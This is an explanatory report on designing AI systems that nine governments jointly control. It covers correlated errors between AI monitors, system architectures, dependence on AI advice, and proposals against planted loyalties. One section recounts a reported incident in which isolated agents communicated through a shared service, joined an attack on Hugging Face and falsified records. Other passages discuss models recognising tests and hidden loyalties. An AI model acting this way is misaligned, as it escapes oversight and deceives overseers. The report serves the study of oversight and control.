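| One type for everyone | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Three types, three holders each | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 22,000 |
| Nine types | 1 in 310,000 | 1 in 12 million |

With three types of device, faults in two of them expose six shares, which is exactly enough under a 6-of-9 rule. Requiring a seventh signature makes a big difference because two faults would no longer be enough. Nine types would be better still, but nine governments might struggle to find nine good manufacturers, and devices from different brands can contain the same chip or software.

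A fault that locked the devices would matter less. If there were a 1% chance that all nine failed at the same time, the chance of blocking a proper request under a 6-of-9 rule would rise from 0.8% to 1.8%.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Designers often use one AI model to check another, and this works badly if both tend to be wrong about the same things. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes an experiment in which ten agents based on the same model traded in a prediction market. Their combined forecasts were right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% that one agent managed alone. A standard formula shows why:

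effective number of forecasters = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of forecasters and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. For copies of the same model, ρ was about 0.68, so ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

Buying models from different companies may help less than expected. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 questions with known outcomes to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. This figure probably exaggerates the problem. Spiro measures error as the gap between forecast and outcome, so an event that surprises every model pushes all their errors in the same direction, even if they reasoned separately. The models tested are also old now.

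On one dataset in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This makes it harder to design a reliable check, because people will want to use the most accurate models as monitors.

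Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose models that fail differently. They collected answers to open-ended questions from 38 models and compressed the answers of each pair together. Two texts that shrink much more together than apart have patterns in common. The researchers then gave the models ten unrelated sets of test questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, pairs with the most similar patterns scored 0.167 for shared wrong answers, and the least similar pairs scored 0.086. Comparing the meaning of the answers hardly distinguished the pairs.

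Diversity can be measured, and selecting for it might halve the excess of shared mistakes but wouldn't eliminate them. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, 1% of dangerous actions will get past both. If their misses are as closely correlated as the forecasts of identical models, about 7% will. The parties should therefore test both monitors on the same attacks and count how often both fail.

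### Four ways to arrange an AI system

A system's structure determines which parts are central. It also distributes information, duties, practical powers and chances to contest a decision, as Boer and Sileno (2018) point out in *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, a chapter they have since revised to cover agents based on language models. The table compares four structures that the nine governments could choose.

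| Structure | What the parties can share | What remains central |
|---|---|---|
| One model under joint instructions | The instructions and the decision to run it | The model |
| One coordinator directing many agents | The individual agents | The coordinator, and any base model the agents have in common |
| Separate services with limited tasks | Each service | Whatever connects the services |
| Legislative, executive and judicial components | Each branch | The key that seals the rules, and the source of the facts |

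A single model is the easiest to inspect because there is only one thing to test. The governments can require six votes for each instruction, but the model still has to interpret what they agreed on, so a hidden loyalty that the test misses could affect every answer.

Adding agents under a coordinator can make a system look more diverse than it is. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system in which 21 agents use different methods to build portfolios, and another agent acts as chief investment officer. The paper warns that if all 22 use the same base model, the apparent diversification could become "a single hidden bet". The risk is mainly in how the agents judge one another's work, since the portfolios come from fixed mathematical methods. The paper recommends using several base models and including some software that doesn't rely on a language model. That would reduce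 shared mistakes, but it would not make the coordinator less powerful. A government that controlled three of the 21 agents would have little say if the coordinator could ignore their proposals.

Central control of specialised components is older than language models. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, had many specialised components that competed to answer each question, and a statistical arbiter selected the answer. Boer and Sileno observe that people call many of today's components agents even though a central program directs most of what they do.

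Eric Drexler developed the idea of separate services in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. He imagined many AI services that each perform a bounded task, instead of one general agent. In the power-grid example, one service could search for flaws, another could write repairs and a third could install them, with a different government in charge of each. A corrupt search service could hide a flaw but couldn't install anything.

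Somebody still has to connect the services. If the governments give that job to an agent that can call every service, they have recreated a coordinator. Boer and Sileno note that researchers have long tried to avoid a single controller or a common memory in systems of this kind, because either can make the whole system brittle. A fixed program that only passes approved repairs from one service to the next would be safer than an agent, but less useful against an attack that nobody had planned for. Separate services seem best for routine work that the parties can describe in advance.

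### Branches of government inside a machine

*A Three-Branch Checks-and-Balances Framework* (Chang, 2025) borrows most directly from constitutions, giving the work of each branch to a different component. A language model acts as the executive and produces the answers. A component called DIKE sets ethical limits, as a legislature would, and another called ERIS interprets them for the case at hand. This may improve the answers, but it is a weak way to divide power. Real branches of government have their own staff and sources of authority, whereas a company that owned all three components could rewrite them all at once.

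*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) describes a system that gives people a larger role. AI agents propose actions, and a separate authorising layer decides whether the rules allow them. One person drafts the rules and two others must sign them. The rules are then sealed with the authorising layer's key in a store that the agents cannot edit. According to the paper, the main condition is that the authorising layer gets its facts from somewhere other than the agent requesting permission, and that the components supplying those facts are intact.

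An agent might ask to disconnect a power station and report that hackers have taken it over. A rule that permits disconnection during an attack gives no protection if the agent's report is the only evidence of one. Whoever has the sealing key can also write the rules alone if the software checks the seal but not the two signatures behind it.

In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) assign the branches to different kinds of actor. AI agents with different owners vote on the rules for their joint work. Software on a public blockchain (a ledger anyone can read) carries out the rules. People judge misconduct, and the penalties fall on the agents' owners. Only people can change the basic rules.

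Even this design has central parts. Four official agents keep the register, run the debates, inspect the process and translate approved rules into code. Ruan and Zhang assume that these four are trustworthy and leave the case where they are not to later work, although every new rule passes through the translator. They also acknowledge that one tampered model could corrupt every agent that uses it, including agents that check each other's work, so they want several suppliers. If most of the agents and the human judges were corrupt, the design would have no defence left. When they published in April 2026, they had run only a small pilot with five agents, and the main experiments were still in progress. The proposal usefully lists what can go wrong, but it does not yet show that the design works.

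### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

All these structures rely on components communicating only through the channels their designers intended. This failed in July 2026, when about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated through an internal service they all used, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

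OpenAI intended the system to have 1,200 agents with no connections between them and no coordinator, but a coordinator emerged. METR estimates that a single agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active, and agents that took its assignments often passed parts of them on to others. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents falsified some of the record of what they did, although only on a small scale. This supports the rule that a monitor should not depend on an agent's own account.

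The investigation had limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. The data missed a small fraction of the activity, and the transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent investigations of such incidents, which would examine whether copies of a model colluded.

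The case is strong evidence that agents can get around weak isolation. It is weaker evidence that any set of components would conspire, because these agents worked for the same company on the same kind of test. Many had also been given impossible tasks, so they shared an interest in fooling the scoring system. An agent and a monitor with opposing goals would have less reason to cooperate. Opposing goals should not be the only safeguard, however, and the parties could also test the isolation by telling some agents to try to contact others.

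Giving each branch its own storage, software supply and records would remove many of the hidden channels. It would also cost more, and over the years engineers would be tempted to merge the duplicates. Merging them to save money could connect two branches, so it should need the same approval as a change to the rules.

### When every party relies on the same AI

The AI can become the central component even if it has no formal power. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. For example, nine governments that hold the keys to a system can intervene, but if the system's own AI tells them what is happening and recommends how to vote, they depend on it for sensing and deciding. Chin and colleagues argue that groups can lose control this way to AI far below superintelligence.

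Suppose the AI wrongly tells all nine governments that a dangerous request is safe. If each follows its advice 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least six approve the request is about 91%. If four of the nine never consulted the AI and could recognise the danger themselves, its mistake could produce at most five votes, one short of the six required. The parties should therefore make sure that enough of them to block a decision get their advice from other sources.

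Officials may find it hard to keep checking a model's advice. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compared models' reasoning with the official explanations of Romanian bills. It concludes that checkers are more likely to miss an invented fact when they lack expertise in the subject, and that the fact is more likely to influence a legislator who has no time to verify it. The models' advice was valuable on clear tasks that the training data covered well, which will encourage busy people to stop checking.

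There is little evidence so far that AI advice leads people to make the same mistakes. Spiro looked at 179 questions on the forecasting website Metaculus that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards what AI models would have predicted, but movement towards the truth explained the shift. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and the comparison began three months after the launch. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually good, with errors well below those of the models, so they might be harder to influence than ministers who have ten minutes to read a briefing.

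In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) considers AI that is much more capable than people. He argues that theories of government assume rulers and the people they rule have roughly comparable minds. Voters may not follow a central bank's models, for instance, but legislators can see whether prices are stable, question the bank's governor and appoint somebody else. If the bank explains itself badly, legislators can still judge it by prices and replace the governor.

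If an AI were far more capable than its overseers, these checks would fail together, because each requires the overseers to judge the AI's work independently. They could not tell whether its explanation was sound, whether another policy would have worked better or whether a penalty was deserved. Rost evaluates an AI with limited legal authority on six criteria and finds structural failures on four. Better institutions might solve two of them, the danger of relying on a single system and the tendency of a very capable body to acquire more and more tasks. He thinks new political theory is needed for the other two, which concern justifying power in terms people can understand and giving them a real ability to contest it.

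One could object that the result is circular, because Rost takes his criteria from democratic thought, which values understandable reasons, and applies them to an AI that he defines as beyond human understanding. He replies that the criteria are not rigged, since they give mixed results for existing institutions. This shows that the criteria can distinguish between institutions, but the verdict on AI still depends on the assumption that people could never follow its reasoning. Rost accepts that the assessment would change substantially if the reasoning were merely hidden and better tools could reveal it.

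The argument also applies when an AI only advises. A group that formally makes every decision but cannot judge the advice it gets is in much the same position as one governed by an AI, and Rost expects this problem to become pressing as AI takes on more advisory work.

### AI systems that protect a balance of power

Developers could also try to make AI systems resist concentration of power. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says that AI should follow the law instead of being loyal to one individual, and that military systems should report to many people. If such a system were ordered to surround a parliament, for example, it might refuse and alert the courts and several commanders. Such refusals would restore some of the resistance that a leader once had to expect from soldiers and officials.

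The law is not always clear, however. Davidson suggests that an AI could act on its best prediction of how the Supreme Court would rule if the judges were acting in good faith. The good-faith condition is there because judges might join a coup. But it also means that, in the most serious disputes, the AI's idea of an honest court would prevail over the actual court, and the AI could end up with the final say that it was designed to keep any person from having.

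Strict obedience to the law might also prevent desirable changes. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, points out that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain. Davidson agrees that even a careful version of the proposal could make some such changes impossible. But he does not think designers can leave the question open, because an automated army will behave in some particular way during a constitutional crisis. Even doing nothing could let a small loyal force win.

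Davidson proposes using models from two companies so that neither company's model becomes central. If the companies trained their models separately, each model could examine the other for secret loyalties. One company's system might then control a military robot while the other's could shut it down. If each system had an independent 5% chance of serving a plotter, the chance that both did would be 0.25%, and a plot would still require both to serve the same plotter.

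The evidence on shared mistakes is only a weak objection to this design. Two models may misread the same question because they learned from similar text, but a loyalty that one executive planted would not normally appear in a rival's model. Two systems therefore protect better against a plot than against an honest error. However, a fault or a hidden loyalty in the second system could disable the robots when the country needed them.

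Rost's argument still applies to who verifies these systems. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) calls for tests of whether AI systems uphold legal rules, not just whether they can do legal work. But a model can behave well in every test because somebody trained it to recognise tests. Davidson says that research on detecting deliberately hidden loyalties is very neglected, since most work on hidden goals deals with ones that arise by accident. He adds that companies' security teams concentrate on preventing theft of the weights, but a plotter only needs to change them.

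None of the possible verifiers is ideal. The developer knows its model best but may employ the plotter. A government can require access, but its leader may be the one who wants a loyal army. Outside evaluators depend on what the others let them see, and another AI system would itself need verification. It seems best to have several verifiers examine the same model and to let any one of them delay the model's use in armed forces until the others have reviewed that verifier's evidence.

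Davidson suggests that each company deposit a copy of its weights in a secure place, where people could examine them years later with better methods, so the proposal doesn't depend on today's tests being good enough. A digital fingerprint would show whether the deposited model was the one in use, and chips could check this regularly. A plotter could no longer count on destroying the evidence, although a discovery after a successful coup would come too late. The deposit would also put the most valuable models of several companies in one place, so no custodian should be able to open it alone. A key split into nine shares, with any six needed to open the deposit, would prevent that, as long as the nine holders did not keep their shares on the same type of device.
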